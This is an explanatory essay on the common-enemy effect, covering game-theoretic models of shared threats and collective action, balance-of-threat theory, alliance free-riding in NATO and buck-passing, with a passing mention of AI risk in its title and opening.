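# When a shared threat makes states cooperate: the common-enemy effect, collective action and AI risk

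## The question and the basic ideas

The common-enemy effect is the rise in cooperation among parties that face the same threat, whether from nature, a person or a group. People most often invoke it to claim that two hostile powers will put their quarrel aside if they face a common enemy. During a walk at the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States against an attack by aliens. Gorbachev was puzzled but agreed that it would, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Some people now hope that the risks of advanced AI will lead rivals to cooperate in the same way.

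Gorbachev's promise was easy to make because nobody had to settle who would pay for the defence, whether the aliens meant to attack both countries, or what would stop one side from sitting out the war while the other fought it. With real threats, somebody has to settle these questions. The claim that a shared threat makes states cooperate is therefore useful only if we specify which features of the threat, of the parties facing it, and of their beliefs about it and each other make joint action likely.

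### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside". *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) introduces a century of research with this line. Two years before Sumner, the German sociologist Georg Simmel had distinguished two effects in *The Sociology of Conflict*. An existing group becomes more united when it goes to war, and separate parties that share an enemy form a coalition where none existed. Simmel also noted that war forces the members of a group so close together that they must either tolerate each other fully or break apart, and that a group often loses its unity once it has beaten all its enemies.

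In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Lewis Coser (1956) turned these remarks into general propositions. One is that conflict with some parties leads to coalitions with others, even between parties otherwise hostile to each other. Another is that a group in constant struggle with outsiders tends to suppress internal disputes, and that if a dispute surfaces anyway, the group splits or forces the dissenters out.

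Other disciplines picked up the idea separately, and *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) traces several of these lines of work. Political scientists used the idea to explain balancing, in which states arm or form alliances against a threatening state. They also used it to explain why a government in trouble at home might seek an enemy abroad. The psychologist Fritz Heider argued in 1946 that two enemies who share a third enemy are in an uncomfortable position, because each helps the third by hurting the other, and that they may become friends as a result. De Jaegher and Hoyer note that in most of this work, the enemy changes the psychology or preferences of the people it threatens. Economists and biologists instead asked whether a threat could make cooperation worthwhile for parties whose feelings didn't change.

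Examples of outside conflict uniting a group are easy to find, which can make the effect seem more reliable than it is. *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein 1976) reviewed empirical tests from four disciplines and concluded that the claim that outside conflict increases cohesion within a group was "not uniformly true" and depended on several intervening variables. Much of the later theory is an attempt to identify those variables.

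The widest survey of that theory is by the economist Kris De Jaegher. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, counts nature, individuals and groups all as possible enemies, and sorts the game-theoretic work (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) into four strands:

- A threat can make each party's own effort more critical to the outcome, so that shirking costs the shirker more.
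- Experimenters study a behavioural effect, in which interaction between groups itself changes how people act.
- Several players can form a coalition against another player in a contest.
- Some models formalise the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, through social relations, through players who care about each other's welfare, or through reputations that build up over repeated play.

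De Jaegher uses "enemy" broadly, for both adversaries that choose their targets and dangers that do not, such as a flood or a disease. An invading army, for example, may well look for the weakest border. This difference matters later, so it helps to reserve "common enemy" for an adversary that chooses its targets and threatens several parties at once, and to call a danger that does not choose its targets a "natural threat".

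### Two games

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each gains more by letting others contribute instead. These problems tend to arise with public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone, whether or not they contributed. Clean air and protection from a shared danger are examples. Free-riding means enjoying such a benefit without contributing one's share.

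Suppose two states, A and B, share a low-lying plain that floods. Each can install a pump at a cost of 3. Each pump prevents damage worth 2 to each state, no matter who bought it. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's net gain and the second is B's.

| | B installs a pump | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs a pump** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B installs a pump, A gets 1 by installing one too and 2 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A gets −1 by installing a pump and 0 by doing nothing. Either way, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't install a pump, and the same is true for B. So neither installs one and both get 0, when both could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice is not to contribute, whatever the others do, though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

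The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether players would learn to reach what theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. The pump game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the bad outcome.

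A greater danger can remove the dilemma. If floods grow worse, so that each pump saves each state 4 instead of 2, a state recovers more than the 3 it spends on a pump, whatever its neighbour does. Having more states makes cooperation harder. Suppose the floods are milder again, but ten states need ten pumps, at 3 each, for the protection that two pumps gave before. Each state still nets 1 if all ten pay. But a state that pays gets back only 0.4 from its own pump, and if the other nine pay, it gains 2.6 by not paying, compared with 1 when there were two states.

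In the next example, only the defence changes. The plain lies behind a dike, and each state must build its own half at a cost of 3. The dike saves each state 4 if it is complete and nothing if only half is built.

| | B builds its half | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds its half** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A does best to build if B builds, and to save its money if B does not. This is a stag hunt, a game in which contributing is the best choice only if the others contribute too, so the outcome depends on trust. The name comes from a story by Rousseau. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) recounts how his hunters all know that they must stay at their posts to catch a deer, but any one of them will run off after a passing hare.

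The dike game has two equilibria, one with a dike and one without. Neither state needs to be generous to reach the good one, but each needs to be confident that the other will build. A should build only if it puts the chance that B will build above three in four, because A loses 3 if the attempt fails and gains 1 if it succeeds. If the dike has ten parts, each built by a different state, and the payoffs stay the same, A needs the chance that all nine others will build to be above three in four. If each decides independently, A has to be about 97% sure of every one of them. A stag hunt among many parties is therefore fragile even when none of them wants to free-ride.

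De Jaegher and Hoyer cite work in evolutionary biology by Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin, who argued in 1992 that a harsher environment can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and that an even harsher one can make joint action the only equilibrium.

### Sums and weakest links

The pumps and the dike differ in how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that his colleagues had nearly always assumed a simple sum, in which party *i* contributes xᵢ and the total protection is X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The pumps work this way. The dike follows a "weakest-link" rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), because the water comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. Hirshleifer added a "best-shot" rule, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), under which only the largest effort counts. A flood forecast is roughly of this kind, since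 the whole plain can use the best forecast and worse ones add nothing to it.

Under the sum rule, my neighbour's effort replaces mine, but under the weakest-link rule, effort by either of us is wasted unless the other matches it, so a shirker loses along with everybody else. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in a public good tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under best-shot than under either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer later found the predicted ordering in the laboratory, with players who moved one after another. Moving in turn probably helps, since a player who has already seen the other contribute needs less trust.

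Hirshleifer used the same reasoning to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, conditions come close to the weakest-link rule. De Jaegher and Hoyer connect the rule to enemies, arguing that an attacker who targets the undefended party turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The two accounts do not fully agree, because a dike defends against nature and yet has a weakest link. Whether a threat chooses its targets is therefore a separate question from whether contributions to a defence add together. Many real cases fall between the pure types. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, discuss "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution has the most effect but does not alone determine the outcome. They find both these and "better-shot" goods common in collective action across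 borders.

### Cohesion, alliance and cooperation between rivals

People who say that a common enemy unites may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

Cohesion occurs within a group that already exists. Sumner's sentence is about this, as is most of the experimental work, including Weisel and Zultan's finding that a threat to the group raises cooperation while a threat felt as personal lowers it. Members of a nation at war usually have a government that can tax them and punish desertion, but two governments dealing with each other have no such authority above them.

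An alliance joins separate groups for a common fight. Coser discussed alliances in their own chapter, "Conflict Calls for Allies", rather than in the one on how outside conflict affects a group's structure. Simmel's examples show that the results vary widely. The Greek cities combined their full strength against Persia but separated again once the danger had passed. The Swiss struggle against Austria and the Low Countries' struggle against Spain produced unions that outlasted the wars. Simmel thought the fight in such cases only triggered a unity that already had other grounds. If he was right, a common enemy does least to unite groups that have the least else in common.

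Rivals can also cooperate on one matter while they go on competing, perhaps bitterly, over the rest. Simmel's best example comes from the British Parliament, where radical Whigs under William Pulteney joined the high Tories to bring down Robert Walpole, himself a Whig. The radical Whigs did so because they hated the Tories and thought Walpole's government was not Whig enough.

Reagan's question to Gorbachev was about this last kind of cooperation, which is the hardest to infer from the other two. Cohesion can even work against it. Sumner attributes peace within a group to war with outsiders, and a public that has united against a foreign power may not forgive a leader who then makes a deal with that power.

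### Three views

One view is that a common enemy makes cooperation rational. If the enemy attacks the weakest point, every party's contribution is decisive, so self-interested rivals will do their part as long as they expect the others to do theirs.

On a second view, states still free-ride when they face a shared threat. Their protection is mostly the sum of what each state contributes, so one state's spending can substitute for another's. Even a frightened state will therefore try buck-passing, which means leaving another threatened state to resist the threat.

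A third view is that the obstacle to cooperation is uncertainty about the threshold at which a danger becomes a catastrophe. If the parties know where the threshold is, they can organise themselves to stay short of it. When they do not, no one can tell whether their own contribution is the one that matters, and joint effort declines.

These views conflict less than they seem to, since each could be right about a different kind of threat. They differ on whether the threat can be directed at some parties and not others, whether one party's effort can replace another's, and how precisely the threshold for disaster is known. They also differ on what rivals must believe about each other before they will act. Good faith on both sides is enough in the dike game but changes nothing in the pump game. All of the views assume that the parties agree on what the threat is. That is a fair assumption about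 a flood, but when the threat is a person, a movement or a government, one state may support another's enemy.

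## The case that a common enemy makes cooperation rational

Rivals who face a common enemy can benefit from cooperating even if they dislike each other as much as before. De Jaegher and Hoyer show this by comparing two self-interested defenders who face a danger that strikes at random with the same two facing an opponent that chooses whom to strike. The defenders have the same costs and the same thing to lose in both cases.

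### A blind threat and an aimed one

The two defenders share a resource worth V to each. Each decides whether to pay C for a defence, without knowing what the other will do. An attack then hits one of them. The resource survives if that defender has paid; otherwise both lose it. One of De Jaegher and Hoyer's examples is an accident at a nuclear plant in one country that damages the environment in several others.

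Let V be 3 and C be 2. Suppose first that the danger is a natural threat, equally likely to hit either party. A lone defender then saves the resource half the time, which is worth 1.5 to each party on average.

| Natural threat | B defends | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A does not** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gives up 2 to defend and gains only 1.5 in expected payoff. The same is true for B, so neither defends and both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The weakest-link rule doesn't apply, even though a single gap is enough to lose everything, because a blind threat hits the gap only by chance. Each defence adds its share to the chance of survival, so the contributions sum, as they did with the pumps.

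If the natural threat is replaced by an attacker who can see which defenders have contributed, the attacker strikes whoever has not. If both have contributed, it does not attack, because an attack would use resources and achieve nothing.

| Common enemy | B defends | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No cell in this table is better for the defenders than the same cell in the first one, and where only one of them defends, both do worse. Yet the defenders can now end up with 1 each, compared with 0 under the natural threat. Free-riding now yields 0 instead of 1.5, because the attacker targets the party that didn't defend. This turns the game into a stag hunt. The attacker unintentionally punishes free-riding, which neither defender could do, and would be better off if it couldn't see the defences.

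The defenders are better off than they would be against a natural threat, but they would do better still with no threat. Cooperation is also possible but not assured. A should defend only if it puts the chance that B will defend above C/V, which is two in three with these numbers. If A has no idea what B will do and puts the odds at even, it should keep the money. De Jaegher and Hoyer concede that theory favours the cautious outcome, but point to laboratory evidence that players of such games often, though by no means always, miss the better one.

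Adding more states widens the difference between the two threats. With n defenders, a natural threat hits each with probability 1/n, so defending returns only V/n to the state that does it, and nobody defends if V < nC. If a defence costs 2 and the resource is worth 15 to each state, seven states will all defend it and eight will all leave it open. A common enemy removes that limit because one undefended part loses everything, however many states there are. Each state therefore wants to defend if all the others do, as long as V > C. The need for trust still grows with the number of states, as with the dike in ten parts.

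### Who has to see what

*Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014) gives three conditions for this result: the defenders move first, they set their defences visibly, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. An attacker who had to choose a target before seeing the defences would have to guess, which would give defenders the same incentive to free-ride as a natural threat does. Keeping defences secret can therefore undo the effect. The good outcome is possible even if the defenders can't see each other's choices, but seeing them would help the defenders reach it. If B can see A contribute, B's best reply is to contribute too, and A, knowing this, can safely go first. Against the natural threat, seeing A's choice would make no difference, because B does better not to contribute whatever A has done.

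An attacker who understood this would try to imitate a natural threat. If it could bind itself to strike at random, the defenders would face the payoffs in the first table again, and neither would defend. But they should not believe such a promise, because an attacker who sees an undefended target will prefer it. De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest that the attacker could make the promise credible by hiring an agent and paying only for random strikes, or by visibly going without any means of watching the defenders. They apply the idea to price cartels, where the "attacker" is the competition authority and the "defence" is each firm's effort to keep the cartel secret. An authority known for spotting the careless firm gives every firm a reason to be careful. If inspectors are paid to audit at random, each firm leaves the precautions to the others and the cartel collapses. The same reasoning gives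 terrorists a motive for random attacks other than spreading fear, which is how earlier writers had explained them.

The defenders, here the public, may also be unsure whether the threat is natural or comes from an enemy. Suppose they think it is natural with probability p. If everybody defends, each still gets 1. A free-rider gets 1.5 if the threat is natural and 0 if there is an enemy, or 1.5p on average. Joint defence can therefore hold as long as p is below 2/3, or 2(V − C)/V in general. Now suppose a government knows the truth and wants only what is best for the public. If it announced that the threat was natural, the defence would collapse, so it would do better to claim an enemy every time. The public would learn nothing from this claim, so it would stay unsure and could go on cooperating. De Jaegher and Hoyer offer this as a rational basis for the idea that governments seek enemies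 abroad for domestic reasons.

The trick also fails if p is above 2/3. The public then will not cooperate at all, even when the enemy is real, and the government can help only by producing hard evidence of the enemy. Two rival states have no government above them to warn them anyway. The nearest equivalent is an ally with better intelligence, and the other allies have a similar reason to discount its warnings, because it gains when they arm.

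De Jaegher and Hoyer also read p more broadly. Working out a separate strategy for every situation takes effort, so people may treat a whole class of situations alike. If enough of these involve an enemy, people can end up contributing even in some that do not. This is the closest the model comes to the old claim that war makes a society more cooperative in general. The effect seems less likely between governments, which usually have the resources to work out separate strategies for an arms treaty and a fishing dispute.

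### When an intelligent attacker weakens defence

In their later paper, De Jaegher and Hoyer found that for some parameter values an intelligent attacker makes joint defence less likely, even though joint defence would be best for the defenders as a whole. An intelligent attacker can also make joint defence more likely when the defenders would be better off not defending jointly. Their 2012 model already contains examples of both effects.

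If the cost of defence, C, falls from 2 to 1 while V stays at 3, a defence against the natural threat returns 1.5 for a cost of 1, so both parties defend and get 2 each. Against the attacker, a lone defence is still useless, because the attacker strikes the other party. Both parties may therefore defend, but it is also possible that neither does. De Jaegher and Hoyer illustrate this with adjoining houses. If fires start by accident and alarms are cheap, each owner installs one whatever the neighbours do, but if an arsonist is choosing the houses, an owner who installs the only alarm on the street wastes the money.

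De Jaegher and Hoyer treat inaction as the outcome that cautious players would favour in this case too, but their own payoffs imply the opposite. When C is 1, an owner should install an alarm if the chance that the neighbour will install one is above one in three, so a 50% chance is enough. The arsonist can still make matters worse than accidental fires would, but only if owners are more pessimistic about each other than De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest.

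A second problem arises when the defenders have little in common to protect. Suppose each holds only a private resource worth 3, defence costs 2 again, and an attack on one does the other no harm. With no defences, each escapes half of the time and gets 1.5 on average. If both defend, each gets 1, so they would be better off unarmed. But once both have armed, neither gains by disarming alone, because the attacker would be certain to choose the unarmed one, leaving it with 0. Burglar alarms work like this, and De Jaegher and Hoyer suggest that arms spending may too, when countries share an enemy but are not neighbours and hardly trade. Each country is then spending to make the other the easier target, although from outside their joint arming could look like solidarity.

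The effect also changes when one party's defence partly covers the other. De Jaegher and Hoyer's example is a missile shield that costs 2. Suppose a strike destroys the whole value of 3 if neither country has a shield, while one country's shield saves half of it when the other country is hit. Against satellites falling at random, a country that builds alone gets an average of 2.25 in protection, so one country builds and the other benefits. A hostile state would always fire at the country without the shield. Building alone then brings only 1.5 in protection, so neither country builds, and the common enemy leads to less defence than the natural threat. If a shield costs only 1, the result reverses, and both countries build against the enemy while only one builds against the satellites.

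So a common enemy makes cooperation rational when the thing at risk is largely shared, one party's effort is a poor substitute for another's, and defence requires more resources than any party would commit alone. When one party's effort can largely replace another's, the enemy helps only if defence requires few resources.

### Rising danger and by-product mutualism

Biologists reached a similar conclusion from the severity of the threat rather than its aim. Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin's argument about harsher environments depends on what a player in a two-player game gains by acting when the other acts, and what it gains by acting when the other does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, both gains are negative. As De Jaegher and Hoyer explain the argument, if the gain from acting when the other acts is the larger one, it also turns positive first as conditions get harsher.

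Suppose two animals each lose 5 by standing guard. One guard saves each animal 2, and a second guard saves each a further 4. If both guard, each saves 6 and loses 5, so both gain. But an animal saves itself only 2 by guarding alone and only 4 by joining the other, so neither has reason to guard. If predators become twice as common, the savings double to 4 and 8. Guarding is then worthwhile for each animal only if the other also guards, which makes the situation a stag hunt. If predators are three times as common as at first, the savings are 6 and 12, and each animal does best to guard whatever the other does.

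Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because the benefit to others is a by-product of self-interest. In reciprocity, by contrast, animals cooperate because they keep track of favours given and received. Mesterton-Gibbons notes that biologists have proposed many examples of reciprocity in nature but proved hardly any, and that without a model that can distinguish the two, almost every example could equally be mutualism. Reciprocity needs a history of dealings that both sides remember and want to continue, which enemies may not have. At the highest level of danger, by-product mutualism lets them cooperate without remembering past dealings or trusting each other.

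The intermediate stag hunt appears only because the second guard adds more than the first. When efforts simply add up, as with the pumps on the flood plain, rising danger turns the dilemma directly into a game in which everyone contributes. The same happens in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model when V rises above 2C under a natural threat, so a severe enough natural threat produces cooperation in both models. They present their prediction as different from the biologists' because they expect cooperation against a common enemy but not against a natural threat. That difference holds only while defence takes a lot of effort relative to the value of what it protects.

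A greater threat does not always increase cooperation, though. In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, De Jaegher (2017) varied the number of attacks on a resource shared by two defenders. More attacks encourage cooperation when the defenders' efforts complement each other only weakly. When the efforts complement each other strongly, more attacks encourage cooperation only if it requires a large sacrifice, and discourage it if it requires a small one. If the attacker sets the number of attacks, the encouraging effect remains only at the lowest degrees of complementarity.

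This does not contradict the two-defender model, in which strong complementarity makes the attacker useful, because the two models make different comparisons. The 2012 model holds the number of attacks at one and varies whether the attacker can aim, while the 2017 model varies the number of attacks. An enemy that targets the weakest party may bring defenders together, but giving that enemy more weapons would not necessarily bring them closer.

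### Networks under attack

In the models so far, cooperation means defence, which is worthless without a threat, so hardly anyone would choose to have the enemy. De Jaegher and Hoyer used a separate model to ask whether an enemy could help people cooperate on something they would want even without one, in this case sharing information through a network.

Each player holds one piece of information, worth 1 to everyone who has it. Two players can form a link if both agree, but the link lowers both their payoffs. Information travels along any chain of links, however long. Suppose ten players form a circle and each link lowers the payoffs of the two players it connects by 3. Everyone then has two links and all ten pieces of information, for a net payoff of 4. Without an enemy, the circle will not last. Any player can drop one link, still receive all the information through the other, and raise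 its payoff to 7. The circle is now a line, and the player next to the end loses 3 for a link that brings in only one piece of information. That player drops the link, the next does the same, and the network unravels until each player has only its own piece, worth 1.

If an enemy can cut one link after seeing the network, the circle still connects everybody. But if a player drops a link to save money, the enemy cuts the remaining line in the middle. That player is left with five pieces of information and one link to pay for, a payoff of 2 instead of 4, so nobody drops a link. Each player gets 4 with the enemy and would have had 1 without it. This is a stronger result than in the defence model, because the players are better off than they would be in complete peace.

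The enemy also makes an empty network stable, because two players who form the first link will lose it at once and get nothing for its cost. When link costs are high, this leaves the players no worse off, since they would have had no network without the enemy either. When a link costs less than the value of the one piece of information it is sure to bring, players without an enemy always end up connected, so an enemy can only put that network at risk. As with the fire alarms, the enemy helps when costs would otherwise prevent cooperation, but endangers cooperation that would have happened anyway.

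Even this result depends on who pays for a link. In *The common enemy effect under strategic network formation and disruption*, Haller and Hoyer (2019) studied a network in which one player bears the whole cost of a link and information still flows both ways. Without an enemy, expensive links are no obstacle, because nine players can each pay for one link to a tenth in the middle and hear from everyone. An enemy who can cut links makes each of those payments less worthwhile, and at high costs the players may end up with no links. The enemy therefore does harm in the same range of costs where it helped when both sides had to agree to a link and pay for it.

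De Jaegher (2022), in *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action*, extends the argument from links to contributions of any size. The adversary waits until everyone has contributed to a public good and then sabotages the smallest contribution as much as it can. If everyone contributes equally, someone who gives slightly less becomes the target and loses a lot, while giving slightly more brings no comparable gain. This asymmetry can keep everyone's contributions high. If the contributions complement each other strongly enough, the contributors are better off with the saboteur than without it. The adversary must again move last and be able to tell who contributed least.

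### Balancing among states

Political scientists had made much the same claim about states well before anyone wrote down these payoffs. The best-known version is balance-of-power theory, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states, each has to secure its own survival, and when one state or coalition becomes strong enough to dominate, the others balance against it. He expected that states with a free choice would join the weaker of two coalitions, because they want power as a means to security and the stronger side is the one that could threaten them next. Joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning.

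Stephen Walt adapted this logic in the 1980s. In his balance-of-threat theory, states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. The threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power (its total resources), proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. A distant great power that appears to have no aggressive aims may therefore attract allies, while a weaker neighbour with an army built for invasion leads others to ally against it. Walt also thought a new ally gains more influence by joining the more vulnerable side. Aggression ought to be rarer if states generally balance, because an aggressor can then expect each advance to bring it more opponents. If states generally bandwagon, each success brings the aggressor more followers.

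Under both theories, states can cooperate without liking each other, as Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1941. Both theories share with the two-defender model the idea that a state can endanger itself by abandoning a rival, because a conqueror that has finished with one victim is stronger and free to attack the next. The model's conditions fit states fairly well. Armies and treaties are hard to hide, and an invader chooses where to attack and could hardly convince anyone that it would choose at random.

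Self-interest can even justify contributing to a rival's defence. De Jaegher and Hoyer cite a model by Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson in which two players fight the same opponent separately, each across several battlefields. If one has more resources, both can gain when it gives some to the other. The giver can gain more than it gives up if the gift makes the enemy divert forces to the poorer player's front.

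Waltz conceded that his theory is imprecise about when a balance will form, and that conditions inside a state may keep it from balancing. The stag hunt suggests another reason for the imprecision. Resisting together and failing to resist can both be stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs. A state that expects the others to give in has good reason to give in first, so bandwagoning may come from the same calculation as balancing, but with less confidence that others will resist.

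De Jaegher and Hoyer assume that the attacker threatens both defenders equally, but of Walt's four ingredients of threat, only aggregate power is the same for everybody. Distance varies from one state to the next, tanks threaten a land neighbour more than an island, and two governments can read different intentions into the same conduct. A state that counts as everyone's enemy on Waltz's measure may therefore, on Walt's, be much more dangerous to one rival than to another.

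## The case that a shared threat still leaves states free-riding

States that face the same danger may still leave each other to pay for defence if one state's soldiers can do the work of another's. The American economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a very large group, each member's part of the benefit is so small that usually nobody contributes voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and unions make membership compulsory. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide some of it alone. The group will still get too little of it, and the member that gains most will contribute more than its share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

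An alliance is a small group of this kind. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the argument to NATO, whose members wanted protection from the Soviet Union. An army that deters an attack on one ally can usually deter an attack on another at little extra cost. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that once NATO was defending Germany and France, adding Belgium cost next to nothing.

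### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, either of which can raise a division of troops at a cost of 7. Each further division adds less security than the one before. Big Atlantis values every division twice as highly as Little Atlantis does because it has twice as much to protect.

| | Worth to Big | Worth to Little | Worth to both |
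|---|---|---|---|
| **First division** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **Second** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Third** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Fourth** | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| **Fifth** | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Big would raise three divisions on its own, and Little would raise one. If they form an alliance, they have four divisions between them. The fourth costs Big 7 but is worth only 6 to it, so Big disbands one. That leaves three, and the third is worth only 4 to Little, so Little disbands its division. Big replaces it, because a third division is worth 8 to Big. The alliance ends up with three divisions, all Big's. Big pays 21 for security worth 36 to it, while Little gets security worth 18 and pays nothing.

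The alliance is also too weak by its own members' standards. A fourth division would be worth 9 to the two states together and cost 7, but neither will buy it. Each state stops adding forces when the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that state, while the alliance would do best to continue until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to all the members combined.

The example exaggerates free-riding because it ignores what Little does with the money it saves. A country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on more defence. Little would then pay something, but still less than its proportional share. If Big were twice as large as Little but otherwise identical, and spent exactly twice as much, an extra division would cost both the same but still be worth twice as much to Big. Big would therefore want to add forces, or Little would want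 to cut them.

Two things can stop this. One is all-out war, in which a country may put everything it can spare into defence however much its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. The other is sharing the cost of each additional unit. If Big pays two-thirds of every division and Little pays one-third, the fourth division costs Big about 4.7 and Little about 2.3. Both gain from buying it and both would lose from buying a fifth, so they agree on four, which is the right number.

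Big might instead threaten to leave Little undefended. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such threats were seldom believable, because a state loses when a country that shares its interests falls to the enemy. The common enemy therefore helps the free-rider in this case. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, the attacker punished whoever failed to contribute, but here Big's three divisions leave the attacker no undefended party to strike.

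### What NATO's accounts show

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction using 1964 data for 14 NATO members, leaving out Iceland. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Britain 7%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. They ranked the countries by size of economy and by the share spent on defence, and found a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation), which was statistically significant at the 5% level. Data for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635.

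The 1964 result depends heavily on which countries are included, though, because there are so few. Excluding the United States and Luxembourg, the largest and smallest economies, lowers the correlation to about 0.19 among the remaining 12, while excluding only Portugal raises it to about 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy, but its rate of spending was the second-highest because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for this case, since a country can't rely on its allies to provide forces that serve a purely national purpose.

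Large states may also spend heavily on defense for reasons unrelated to alliances. Testing this requires comparing allied states with unaligned ones, and Oneal and Whatley (1996) noted in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88* that researchers had rarely done so.

A comparison within NATO is better evidence. The members paid for their own forces but split the bill for pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure by negotiated percentages. According to Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the 14 countries' combined income and 74% of their military spending, but paid 37% of the infrastructure bill. Smaller countries tended to spend a larger share of their income on infrastructure (the correlation between income and burden was −0.538). The allies and their enemy were the same in both cases. The sharing rule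 is not the only possible explanation, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and brought money to their hosts. But the reversal can't be explained simply by large countries being responsible and small ones irresponsible.

### The rise in NATO spending since 2014

The United States no longer spends the largest share of its gross domestic product on defence, as it did in 1964. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5%, Lithuania 4%, Latvia 3.7% and Estonia 3.4%, compared with 3.2% for the United States. The United States still accounted for well over half of the alliance's total spending. Every member with armed forces met the 2% target that the allies had set in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, up from only three members in 2014.

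At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies pledged to reach 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending such as roads, ports and protection against cyberattacks. Spain said it could do its part with about 2.1%. The allies plan to review the pledge in 2029, and as of 2026 it is too early to say whether they will keep it.

The Russian threat and American pressure could each explain the rise. The threat explains well which states spend most, since Poland and the Baltic states border Russia, whereas the United States has pressed every ally. It explains Belgium and Spain less well. Both spent less than 1.5% of GDP on defence in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and reached 2% in 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency and demanded more.

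The two causes are also hard to separate, because doubt about American protection matters only to a country that thinks it may need protecting. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, a European state that expects less help from the United States has lost some free defence and will replace part of it. They predicted that appeals to fairness would fail and divide the allies. A threat to withhold protection, by contrast, works if the allies come to believe the United States values their safety less than they had assumed.

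### Buck-passing and chain gangs

A state may be willing to resist alone if it has to, but prefer that someone else do it. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick illustrate this with a game in which two allies can split the cost of a defence or one can pay all of it. Suppose the defence is worth 3 to each ally and costs 2 in total. If both pay, each nets 2. If only one pays, it nets 1 and the other nets 3. If neither pays, both get 0.

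Each ally would now rather pay for everything than go undefended, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It isn't a stag hunt either, because the more A trusts B to pay, the less reason A has to pay. A should pay only if it thinks the chance that B will pay is below one in two. If each ally independently pays half of the time, neither pays one time in four, even though either would have been willing to pay for everything.

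The opposite mistake is to follow an ally into an avoidable war. Christensen and Snyder (1990) pointed out that Waltz's theory predicts both errors in a world of several great powers, but not which will occur. *Chain gangs and passed bucks* compares allies who make this second mistake to prisoners shackled together, who all have to go where one of them goes. If a state can't risk its ally's defeat, it has to fight when the ally fights. As E-International Relations explains, a hawkish ally that knows this can behave recklessly.

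Christensen and Snyder argue that a state's choice between joining an ally's fight and leaving it to others depends on whether its leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, European general staffs expected quick victories for whoever attacked, so Germany thought it could not wait to see how Austria-Hungary fared, and France thought the same about Russia. In the 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches expected attackers to get stuck. Britain, France and the Soviet Union therefore each had some reason to let the others absorb Germany's first attack, and in 1940 France fell in six weeks.

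In this account, states' behavior depends on how fast their leaders believe conquest would be, even if they are wrong. If leaders expect it to be fast, they see an ally's army as irreplaceable, because there would be no time to raise another, and states come close to the weakest-link case. If leaders expect it to be slow, they believe one state's effort can replace another's later, so waiting seems safe. Allies facing the same enemy can therefore show too much solidarity in one decade and too little in another.

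### States that are divided at home

All these arguments treat a state as a single decision-maker that weighs costs and benefits. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Unanswered Threats* (2004) that many states fail to balance because they cannot act as one. He called this underbalancing and traced it to four domestic conditions. Elites may disagree about whether a threat exists or what to do about it. Even elites who see the danger may be split into hostile factions. Society may be too divided to accept the sacrifices that balancing requires, and the government may be too weak to risk asking for them.

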